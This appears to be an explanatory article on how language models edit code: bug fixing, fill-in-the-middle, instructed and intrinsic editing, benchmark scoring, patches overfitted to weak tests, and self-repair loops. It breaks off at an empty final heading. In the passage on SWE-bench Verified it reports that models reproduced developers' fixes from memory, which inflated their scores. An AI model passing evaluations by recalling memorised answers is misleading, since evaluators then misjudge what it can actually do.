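# Kinds of code editing by language models: bug fixing, fill-in-the-middle completion, and editing with and without instructions

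## What is a code edit, and what can a model be given to make one?

In code editing, a language model (a program trained to predict text) changes existing source code. This differs from code generation, in which the model writes a new program from a description. Much of everyday programming is closer to editing. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits* (2026) cites a finding that incremental edits make up over 70% of the changes in commit histories, which record each saved batch of changes to a project.

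Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor offer edits in several settings. Researchers call it bug fixing when a test fails and the code needs repair, and fill-in-the-middle (FIM) completion when the developer's cursor marks a gap that needs filling. In instructed editing, the developer types a request. In intrinsic editing, the developer keeps working without typing a request, and the assistant predicts the next change from the last few.

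### How a model writes code

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a variable name or a run of spaces. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This produces a function one token at a time, from left to right, until a stopping rule ends the process. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the Codex model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. A separate production version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot. In the paper, they cut off Codex's output as soon as it began a new line with text such as "def" or "class", because the model would otherwise have kept writing more functions.

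A model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same input can yield different programs. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Chen and colleagues found that one Codex model did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt, and at 0.8 when it had a hundred attempts and only one had to be correct.

The model only produces new text. Other software turns that text into an edit by using it to replace or extend the old code, for instance by swapping in a rewritten function or inserting lines at the cursor. As Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, an ordinary left-to-right model can take account only of the prefix, the text before the point where it is writing. This is a limitation for editing, because a developer working in the middle of a file has relevant code on both sides.

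### Versions and diffs

Gupta, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) define an edit formally in *GrACE*, a method for predicting edits from earlier edits. For successive versions v₀, …, vₙ of a file, the edit δᵢ,ⱼ is the difference between versions i and j, treated as a function that turns vᵢ into vⱼ, so that δᵢ,ⱼ(vᵢ) = vⱼ. The definition covers changes of any size, from a corrected typo to a rewritten module, and does not include the reason for the change.

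Programmers usually read an edit as a diff, which lists the lines removed and added between two versions. In the "unified" format described in the GNU manual, a minus sign marks a removed line, a plus sign marks an added line, and a space marks a line common to both versions. A modified line appears as a removal followed by an addition. GNU's *Unified Format* gives three lines of unchanged context as the default.

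A small Python function makes a convenient example. Its job is to return the last n elements of a list:

```python
def last_n(items, n):
    return items[-n:]
```

In Python a negative index counts from the end, so `items[-2:]` runs from the second-last element to the end of the list. The function goes wrong when n is 0. A note in the Python manual covers the reason: -0 is still 0. The slice therefore starts at the beginning, and the caller gets the whole list instead of an empty one. A two-line guard repairs the fault, and the diff looks like this:

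```diff
@@ -1,2 +1,4 @@
 def last_n(items, n):
+    if n == 0:
+        return []
     return items[-n:]
```

The numbers between the @ signs mean that two lines starting at line 1 of the old file have become four lines starting at line 1 of the new file.

### How evaluators decide whether an edit is right

The usual check is a test suite, a collection of short programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. One test for `last_n` would call it with the list [1, 2, 3] and n = 0 and check that it returns an empty list. The old version fails this test and the new one passes.

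A test suite checks only some of a program's behaviour, however. The faulty version of `last_n` would pass a suite that tried only n = 1 and n = 2. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) therefore treats passing every test as a practical proxy for correctness, not a guarantee of it. A suite for an edit must also reject the unedited code; otherwise a model could score by changing nothing. In *Can It Edit?*, Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023) built CanItEdit, a benchmark of instructed edits, and verified that each intended new version passed its whole suite and each old version failed at least one test.

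Because answers vary from sample to sample, researchers report results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing a larger number of answers, N, and counting the number r that pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers, picked from the N without replacement, all fail. If 3 out of 10 answers pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Estimating pass@5 from the pass rate as 1 − 0.7⁵ gives only 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

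The share of problems solved depends heavily on k, the number of samples per problem. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure applies in practice only if something, such as a test suite, can pick the correct answer out of the hundred. For a developer who sees one suggestion in an editor, the one-sample figure applies.

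Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Next Edit Prediction*, drew their problems from large public projects whose dependencies and build settings made it impractical to run the code. Their strictest measure is exact match, the share of predictions identical to the developer's edit. Chen and colleagues had objected to this kind of matching because it cannot account for the many different programs that behave alike. For example, changing the last line of `last_n` to `return items[-n:] if n else []` fixes the bug as well as the guard does and passes the same tests, but it would count as a miss if the developer had written the guard. Exact match does measure whether the model produced the change the developer went on to make, which tests do not, and this matters most when nobody has stated what change is wanted.

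### What a model can receive

Cassano and colleagues describe instructed editing as a function M(c, I) → c′, where c is the original code, I the instruction and c′ the modified code. The function here is the model, whereas for Gupta and colleagues the function is the edit itself. The two fit together: an edit maps one version to the next, and the model has to work out which edit its inputs call for. Gupta and colleagues express that second task as a probability,

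P(vₙ | L, vₙ₋₁, Δ¹, …, Δᵐ),

that is, the probability of the new version given the locations L to change, the current version, and m earlier edits. Putting the two notations together, and adding a term for evidence that the code is faulty, gives a general form:

P(c′ | c, I, L, F, H)

L is the edit location, F the evidence of failure and H the edit history. Everything after c is optional. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits* describes a line of research that used none of the four optional inputs and treated editing as a kind of machine translation, with the old code as input and the new code as output. Such a model can rely only on patterns learned from its training data to decide which change to make.

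An instruction can be a detailed plan or a few words. A location can be a gap, a highlighted passage or a line number, and it need not come from the developer. Gupta and colleagues treat finding the location as a separate problem. In an editor, the cursor is a good indication of the location; otherwise, another model can predict it. Evidence of failure includes failing tests and error messages.

The least obvious thing to give a model is the history of earlier edits. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) defined an early version of the task, in which a model had to finish a partly edited piece of code by learning from edits in the surrounding code. The paper distinguished this from code completion because the model works on edits rather than on code. Gupta and colleagues loosened the requirement that the earlier edits be nearby, so an edit hundreds of lines away can count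 if it is relevant to the next one. Their version also doesn't require the history to be complete or consecutive.

Real tools combine these inputs. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests instructed edits in which the model must also take account of highlighted code and the cursor position, combining I and L. Microsoft describes its current system in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). The prompt contains recently viewed code, the current file, the developer's recent edits as a unified diff, and a short block with the line at the cursor, but no request from the developer about what to change. The cursor is only a hint, because the model may propose a change anywhere in the file or in another file, or propose no change.

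### Where the four kinds come from

The division into four kinds comes from the related-work section of *Can It Edit?*. Cassano and colleagues wrote that earlier studies had dealt mostly with bug fixing, "a specific subset of code editing"; fill-in-the-middle completion, "an inference strategy that requires specific insert locations"; and intrinsic editing, which "involves editing code without a specified instruction". They added more recent work on edits guided by natural language, which was their own subject. They used this division to place their new benchmark in the literature, but sorted the edits in the benchmark by the purpose of each change.

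Bug fixing is defined by its purpose, fill-in-the-middle by its method, and intrinsic editing by the absence of a particular input, so the categories inevitably overlap. In *Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models* (2022), an editing version of Codex received faulty programs with the instruction "Fix bug in the program" but no information about where the bug was. This is bug fixing by purpose and instructed editing by input. The model produced 15 correct patches, compared with 16 when the instruction also identified the faulty statement. The shorter instruction hardly describes a change and only indicates that a fault exists, so it is closer to F than to I.

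Fill-in-the-middle also overlaps with the other kinds of editing, since the gap can be exactly where a bug needs fixing. Calling it an "inference strategy", meaning a way of running a model after training, is only partly right, because Bavarian and colleagues obtained the ability by rearranging part of the training data.

Other papers use the term "code editing" in different ways. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) uses it only for changes made on a written instruction and lists bug fixing as one example. A broad survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), groups fill-in-the-middle with ordinary completion and bug fixing with editing. Scores for "code editing" in two papers may therefore come from quite different tasks.

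Classifying edits only by the model's input makes the division more consistent. The model may have evidence of failure, a marked gap, a written request, or only the code and its recent history. Some cases combine these inputs, and we can write the combination in the notation. For example, a request (I) that comes with a failing test (F) is P(c′ | c, I, F).

### One repair, four routes

The guard in `last_n` can come out of any of the four settings.

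Suppose first that the model receives the function and the failing test, with a message that the test expected [] and got [1, 2, 3]. The test states the wanted behaviour explicitly, but only for one case. The model has to find the cause in the slice and generalise from the example, since the function should return an empty result for any list when n is 0.

In the fill-in-the-middle setting, the prefix is the line that begins with `def` and the suffix is the `return` line. The model generates a middle, and the new code is the prefix, middle and suffix joined together. The model is given the location of the edit but not its purpose. Python will run the function with nothing in the gap, and a docstring, the short description that programmers put at the top of a function, would fit there at least as naturally as a guard. A comment at the end of the prefix, such as "n may be 0", would make the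 guard more likely, but it would also act as an instruction. The model can insert lines but cannot change the `return` line, so it cannot make the one-line repair.

A written request such as "Return an empty list when n is 0" gives the model a general rule, so the model doesn't have to work out what is wrong. It still has to find where to make the change and leave the rest of the file as it was, a condition that *Cascaded Code Editing* includes in its definition of the task.

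For the intrinsic case, imagine that the same file contains a sibling function that returns the last n lines of a text, and that the developer has just made this edit:

```diff
 def last_lines(text, n):
     lines = text.splitlines()
+    if n == 0:
+        return []
     return lines[-n:]
```

With no failing test or instruction, the model has to connect the two functions through the slice they share and predict that the developer will want the same guard in `last_n`. The precedent is strong evidence of how the edit should be worded, but weaker evidence that the developer wants it. The developer may not want the guard if no caller passes 0 to `last_n`, or if some caller relies on getting the whole list back. Passing tests would not show whether the developer wants the edit, so evaluators of intrinsic editing often look at what developers actually did.

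| Kind of editing | What the model receives besides the code | What it has to infer | How evaluators usually judge success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Evidence of failure (F), such as a failing test or an error message; sometimes the faulty line (L) | The cause, often the place, and the general rule behind the failing case | Tests, including the one that failed before; pass@k |
| Fill-in-the-middle completion | A marked gap (L), with the code before and after it | What belongs in the gap, and where the new text should stop | Tests on the completed code; sometimes exact match |
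| Instructed editing | A written request (I); sometimes highlighted code or a cursor position (L) | The place, unless marked, and any details missing from the request | Tests that the old code fails and the new code should pass; pass@k |
| Intrinsic editing | Usually recent edits (H), often with a cursor position (L) | Whether the developer wants a change, which one, and often where | Exact match with the developer's real edit, scoring by another language model, or acceptance by users |

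## How does a model fix a bug, and how is the fix judged?

Fixing a bug takes four steps: observing a failure, locating the code responsible, writing a patch (the set of changed lines) and validating it, usually by running tests. For example, calling `last_n` with n = 0 returns the whole list instead of an empty one. The error traces back to the slice `items[-n:]`. The patch adds a guard for n = 0, and rerunning the call now returns an empty list.

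A language model can carry out all four steps or only write the patch. The current version of *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) covers 66 systems released up to April 2026. It describes how research moved quickly from prompting a model with one faulty function to building systems that work across a repository, the full collection of a project's files. The difficulty of a repair depends mostly on what the model receives at the start.

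### What the model knows about the fault

A model that sees only the faulty function has to infer the intended behaviour from names and common usage. The code of `last_n`, for example, doesn't show whether the function should return the whole list when n is 0. A failing test or a docstring supplies some of the missing information.

Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *OctoPack*, compared tests with docstrings. Their benchmark, HumanEvalFix, contains 984 faulty functions, made by planting one bug by hand in each solution to the 164 HumanEval problems in six programming languages. Every faulty function still runs but fails at least one test. One function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The correct version computes `abs(elem - elem2)`, but the faulty version leaves out `abs`, so every negative difference counts as close. For the list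 [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] and a threshold of 0.5, the faulty version returns True instead of False.

Given the function and its tests, GPT-4 fixed 47.8% of the bugs at the first attempt, averaged over the six languages. OctoCoder, the open model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained, fixed 27.0%. With the docstring in place of the tests, GPT-4 reached 80.7%. This higher score probably reflects code generation more than repair, because a model with the docstring can ignore the faulty code and write the function from scratch. GPT-4 scored 78.3% when it had to write the functions that way.

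When models were given only the faulty function and its tests, they often returned the function unchanged or added new bugs. They had the most trouble with bugs that required deleting code. In Python, GPT-4 fixed 56.0% of the bugs caused by a wrong operator but only 38.7% of those caused by excess code.

A model can also be given an error trace, which lists the function calls in progress when a program crashed and shows the line where it stopped. *DebugBench* (Tian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested how much such messages help. The team collected solutions to programming puzzles from the website LeetCode, all posted after the two GPT models they tested had finished training, and had GPT-4 plant bugs of 18 types. They kept a faulty program only if it failed a test, which left 4,253 programs in C++, Java and Python. GPT-4 repaired 75.0% of them. Three experienced programmers, who could use debugging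 tools, repaired 193 of the 216 they tried. The programmers took about 20 minutes per bug, and GPT-4 took less than ten seconds. GPT-4's success ranged from 93.6% for missing colons to 55.9% for programs with four bugs at once. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that planted bugs may not be as intricate as real ones.

Adding messages from a run of the program helped with syntax errors and references to things that didn't exist, because the trace pointed to the faulty line. It did not help with logic errors and sometimes made the results worse. A trace is useless for the bug in `last_n`, because calling the function with n = 0 raises no error. If the unwanted elements later cause a crash, the trace ends in the code that received them.

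The results also depend on the model, and not only on its size. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that larger models tended to do better, but that CodeLlama, which had extra training on code, consistently beat a larger general-purpose LLaMA model on several benchmarks. Smaller models also produced some correct patches that larger ones missed.

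### Finding the fault in a large project

Fault localization means finding the code responsible for a failure. One long-standing method records which lines each test runs, then ranks lines highest if failing tests run them and passing tests mostly don't. This can single out one function among thousands, but it can't narrow the search within `last_n`, where every test runs the same line.

Telling a model which line is faulty may help little when the program is short. In *Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models*, the Codex editing model produced only one more correct patch when it was given the faulty line. If the faulty line is known, a model can also repair the program by deleting that line and filling the gap.

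Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *SWE-bench* that location matters more in a large project. They built their benchmark from GitHub, a website where developers share code, report problems as "issues" and propose changes as "pull requests". They started with about 90,000 pull requests to 12 Python projects and kept those that were merged (accepted into the project's code), resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and discarded changes that didn't make any failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

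In SWE-bench, the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the developers' own fix changed about 33 lines. After the model submits a patch, the evaluators run the tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with others that check existing behaviour. Some issues ask for new features, so SWE-bench doesn't only test bug fixing. In the notation P(c′ | c, I, L, F, H), an issue is a written request (I) that often includes a description of a failure (F).

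These projects were far too long for the models of 2023 to read whole. Jimenez and colleagues therefore used a keyword search to choose which files to show. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues this way, the best result in their first round of tests. They also varied the code that it received:

| Code given to Claude 2 | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Files from the keyword search, up to 13,000 tokens | 1.96% |
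| Files from the keyword search, up to 27,000 tokens | 1.87% |
| Files from the keyword search, up to 50,000 tokens | 1.22% |
| Exactly the files that the developers edited | 4.8% |
| The same files, reduced to the edited lines and 15 lines either side | 5.9% |

Raising the prompt limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased the average share of the right files in the prompt from 30% to 51%, but it also brought in more irrelevant code, and Claude 2 resolved fewer issues. Showing Claude 2 only the code around the right lines tripled its score, but it still failed on 94% of the issues. Some of those failures may have occurred because the prompt left out code that the fix depended on, but writing a correct patch was probably a bigger obstacle for Claude 2 than finding where to make the change.

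Published repair scores are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues warn that two papers can report results on the same benchmark but use different versions of it, allow different numbers of attempts, or differ in whether they assume the system is told where the fault is.

### Searching, editing and testing in one loop

The 2023 set-up had to choose the files before the model had read any code. A coding agent avoids this because it chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. It is a language model connected to tools that search files, change them and run commands. Yang and colleagues call such systems "agentic", and call systems "procedural" if their designers fix the order of the steps in advance.

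*SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a simple agent of this kind. Epoch AI uses it to test models on the benchmark of the same name, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers screened for unclear descriptions and unsuitable tests. The model has one tool for running commands and two for viewing and changing files. It takes an action, reads the output and continues until it submits its work or exceeds a token limit.

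Suppose an issue complains that a report prints every entry when the user asks for the last 0. An agent might proceed like this:

1. It searches the project for the code that prints the report and finds a call to `last_n`.
2. It writes a short script that calls `last_n([1, 2, 3], 0)`, runs it and gets `[1, 2, 3]`, which confirms the fault.
3. It adds the guard and runs the script again, which now prints an empty list.
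4. It runs the project's existing tests. One fails, because another function relied on getting the whole list back.
5. It opens that function, changes it and runs the tests again.

The agent runs the code both to locate the fault and to validate the patch, so the two steps are no longer separate. If the check in step 4 fails, the agent uses the failure to decide where to edit next. Correcting its own patch in this way is called self-repair.

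On SWE-bench Verified, the final judgement comes from tests the agent hasn't seen, not from the agent's own checks. Epoch AI also blocks network access and deletes the part of the project's history that follows the issue, so the agent can't look up the developers' fix.

### Why a patch that passes the tests can still be wrong

Tian and colleagues define a correct repair using the set R of all pairs (x, y) of an input and its desired output. If a(x) is the program's actual output, the program has a bug when a(x) ≠ y for some pair in R, and a correct repair makes a(x) = y for every pair in R. Evaluators can't check all of R, which is usually infinite, so they check a finite set of tests, T. A repair can therefore pass every test in T and still be wrong for other inputs.

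If T leaves out part of R, a wrong patch can pass. Researchers call such a patch overfitted to the tests. If T requires something that is not in R, a correct patch can fail.

Here is an overfitted patch for `last_n`:

```diff
 def last_n(items, n):
-    return items[-n:]
+    return items[len(items) - n:]
```

The new line calculates where the last n elements begin instead of counting from the end. For the list [1, 2, 3] and n = 0, the slice starts at position 3 and is correctly empty. The patch also gives the right answers for n = 1, 2 and 3, and it looks neater than a guard. But with n = 4, the starting position is 3 − 4 = −1, which in Python means the last element, so the function returns [3], whereas the old code returned all three elements. The patch fixes one bug but introduces another, which only a test with n larger than the length of the list would reveal.

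When the tests are weak, generating many candidate patches and keeping one that passes increases the chance of accepting an incorrect one, because each extra candidate could pass by luck.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often developers would reject patches that had passed the tests. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, written by AI agents using five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. After METR adjusted for the 68% acceptance rate by treating it as a perfect score, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that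 passed the tests.

This figure covers more than overfitting. METR sorted the rejections into patches that failed to solve the problem, patches that broke other code, and patches with poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first two mean that the program behaves wrongly. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the faults.

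### When the tests reject correct patches

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found wrongly rejected patches for only one issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a much larger problem. OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, audited 138 of its 500 tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

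The two results are compatible. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's small sample came from a wider range of models. When a weak model fails a test, its patch is usually wrong. As models improve, unfair tests account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific details of the developers' solution. In one task, the model had to make a diagram tool use Python's type hints. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the issue, so a patch that solved the problem under any other function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. For example, one pull request had fixed three issues, and the model received only one of them but had to pass the tests for all three.

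The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still well above the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's other objection was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. It had GPT-5 question three models about each task over up to 15 turns. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the developers' fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could write out the whole fix from just a task's identifier. Deleting the project's history, as Epoch AI does, can't prevent this, because the information is in the model.

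Contamination especially helps a model on tasks with unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from a later version of the software.

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, the best score was 80.9%. By September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.00%, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Vals AI had also stopped running the benchmark on new models by then. If Vals AI used all 500 tasks with their original tests, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had found flawed. A capable model might guess some unstated requirements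 from a project's conventions and might remember others, but the score doesn't show which it did.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark meant to measure directly whether a patch is good enough to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks based on their own code and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as "blockers", which a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the criteria it meets, weighted by importance.

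Several of the grading methods deal with the weaknesses of ordinary tests:

- To avoid rejecting a good patch over a function name, another language model adapts the tests to the names and wording that the patch uses.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. A test that passes on the faulty code doesn't detect the bug.
- Limits on which files a patch may change, and by how much, penalise unnecessary edits.
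- Before a task goes into use, its author tries to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted, and then checks that a valid but unusual one isn't rejected.

Some criteria cover faults that comparing inputs and outputs cannot detect. One task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that every warning in a C++ program should use. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainers had classed this fault as a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

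Another maintainer might have accepted the same patch. METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so "mergeable" is partly a matter of opinion. Outsiders also have a hard time checking FrontierCode's grading, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's listing for a later version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

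Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects than the original and has 43% more blockers. Its tasks include security patches and speed improvements as well as bug fixes. Cognition put more weight on what it calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a developer could infer from the code, such as fixing every instance of a bug. If an issue reports the n = 0 fault in `last_lines`, and `last_n` in the same file has the same fault, a thorough patch fixes both. A patch for `last_lines` alone would resolve the reported fault and pass any test written from the issue.

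Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at release, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These are average scores, not shares of patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so the share of patches that clear every blocker is at least as high as the average score.

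The stricter criteria and larger tasks also widened the range of scores. The eight models that Cognition compared scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1, and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0.

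## Is it worth letting a model repair its own code?

Self-repair runs in a loop. The model writes a program, and other software runs the tests. If any test fails, the model gets the program back with feedback and writes a new version. The loop ends when all the tests pass or the attempts run out.

A repair attempt usually helps, but it uses a model call that could instead write a new program from the description alone. For capable models with reliable tests, a round or two of repair now works about as well as writing new programs, or slightly better. Small models tend to do better starting again, and models often gain nothing from repair when they have no outside evidence of failure.

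### Two early versions of the loop

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, showed models a few worked examples of debugging and did no extra training. They compared several kinds of feedback, including one in which the model explains its own code line by line. One task was to translate 560 C++ functions into Python, with ten tests for each:

| Feedback | Codex | GPT-4 |
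|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt only) | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| A notice that the code is wrong | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| Test results | 91.6% | 88.8% |
| Test results and the model's own explanation | 92.5% | 90.4% |

For Codex, most of the gain came with the bare notice, which contains no information about the fault.

A model can also correct its code by explaining it, even without tests or error messages. Programmers call this "rubber duck debugging", after the habit of explaining code to a toy duck until the mistake becomes obvious. Chen, Lin and colleagues tried it on Spider, a benchmark of questions that a model answers by writing database queries. One question asked which customers had both "On Road" and "Shipped" as an order status. The model's first query found customers with either status. After explaining the query and comparing it with the question, the model wrote a second query that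 required a single order to have both statuses, which is impossible. Its third query was correct. The model saw the first rows of each query's result but was not told whether they were right.

When Codex was asked to judge its own queries with explanations, its score on Spider rose from 81.3% to 84.1%. Without explanations, its score didn't change. The other three models gained about a point or less either way.

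*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the model write a short note after each failure about what went wrong, and put the note in the next prompt. The model also wrote its own tests, up to six per problem. GPT-4's score on HumanEval rose from 80.1% to 91.0%, but on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

Shinn and colleagues blame the model's tests for the fall. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. But those programs would have been wrong without the loop too, so unless the fall was due to chance, the loop must have broken some correct programs. It could have done so often, because 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the model's tests were correct.

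On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% without the loop and 68% with it. With the notes but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it kept editing programs that were already right. With the tests but no notes, it solved 60%. Each 8-point difference is only four problems.

These gains mostly compare a loop of several attempts with a single attempt, so they include the benefit of simply trying again.

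### What a repair has to beat

Suppose that a newly sampled program passes with probability 0.3, that attempts are independent, and that the tests reliably recognise a correct program. At least one of two new samples then passes with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If q is the chance that a repair works after a failure, one sample followed by a repair if needed succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7q. If a repair takes as much compute as a new sample, repairing is better only when q is above 0.3.

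If the model needs one call to write the feedback and another to write the repair, the fair comparison is with three fresh samples. At least one of them passes with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, so the repair's chance of success, q, must exceed 0.357/0.7 = 0.51. In general, a repair that takes m calls must succeed more often than 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where p is the chance that a fresh sample passes.

Real failures are not independent, because some problems are harder than others. A failed first attempt is a sign that the problem is hard for the model, so the next fresh sample is less likely to pass as well. This lowers the bar for repair. All three rows below have the same average success rate of 30%:

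| How success varies between problems | Two samples | Three samples | Bar for a one-call repair | Bar for a two-call repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on every problem | 0.51 | 0.657 | 30% | 51% |
| 0.6 on half, 0 on the other half | 0.42 | 0.468 | 17% | 24% |
| 1 on 30%, 0 on the rest | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0% | 0% |

A one-call repair should succeed more often than a fresh attempt would after the first has failed. That threshold is (pass@2 − pass@1) / (1 − pass@1), which anyone can calculate from published scores. In *Pdb or Not to Be*, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) ran a coding agent three times on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With GPT-OSS-120B, pass@1 was 56.7% and pass@2 was 64.7%. If the runs had been independent, pass@2 would have been about 81%. After one failed run, a fresh run succeeded only about 18% of the time, so a repair that uses as much compute would have to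 beat that figure instead of 57%.

Correlation probably lowers q too, since the failures left to repair are mostly on hard problems. Correlation therefore doesn't show that repair is the better choice, and only an experiment on the model's own failures can show whether it is.

### The comparison at equal cost

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested self-repair with Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They used HumanEval and 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles from introductory to competition level. For each task, the model wrote several initial programs, then one or more repairs of each failed program, with a short explanation of the fault before each repair. They compared the pass rate with that of fresh samples. For example, they compared 10 initial programs and one repair of each with 20 fresh samples.

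To avoid running every combination of program and repair counts from scratch, they generated 50 initial programs per task and up to 25 repairs of each, then drew 1,000 random subsets for each combination.

When a model repairs its own code, spreading the budget over many different first attempts consistently works better than repairing a few attempts many times, probably because one of them is more likely to be nearly right. With GPT-4 on APPS, 10 initial programs with one repair each had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh samples, while two initial programs with 10 repairs each had only 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh samples. The best combination of initial programs and repairs beat fresh sampling by 8%. Code Llama gained up to 10% from repair on HumanEval, while GPT-3.5 gained at most 3% there and very little on APPS.

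This way of counting slightly favours repair, because it counts an explanation and its repair as one sample. Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis with token counts instead and found the same broad pattern. Repair looked somewhat less useful when the model worked on one program at a time and stopped at the first success.

Only 10.8% of GPT-4's repairs on APPS passed the tests. Self-repair could still compete with drawing fresh samples, because those also did badly on tasks where the first attempts had failed.

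Olausson and colleagues suspected that poor explanations of the bugs were limiting self-repair, so they had stronger models write the explanations. On HumanEval, 9.1% of Code Llama's repairs passed when it explained its own mistakes, 20.1% with explanations from GPT-3.5 and 39.3% with explanations from GPT-4. On APPS, GPT-4's explanations raised GPT-3.5's rate from 4.7% to 11.5%. In every pairing, the weaker model did better with the stronger model's explanations than with its own, and better than when it sampled new programs from scratch.

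They also recruited 16 people, nearly all graduate students, to explain the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation:

| Task difficulty | Repairs that passed with GPT-4's explanations | With human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4's explanations of bugs were plainly wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human ones. One program was supposed to name the candidate with the most votes, but it named a winner only if a candidate had more than half of them. GPT-4 incorrectly said the program should also accept exactly half. The human participants had an advantage, however, because they could read two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own.

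For most explanations, either none or all of the 25 repairs based on them worked. For one program, no repairs based on GPT-4's first explanation worked, but all 25 based on its second did. Generating more repairs from the same explanation is therefore usually a waste.

### What has changed with newer models

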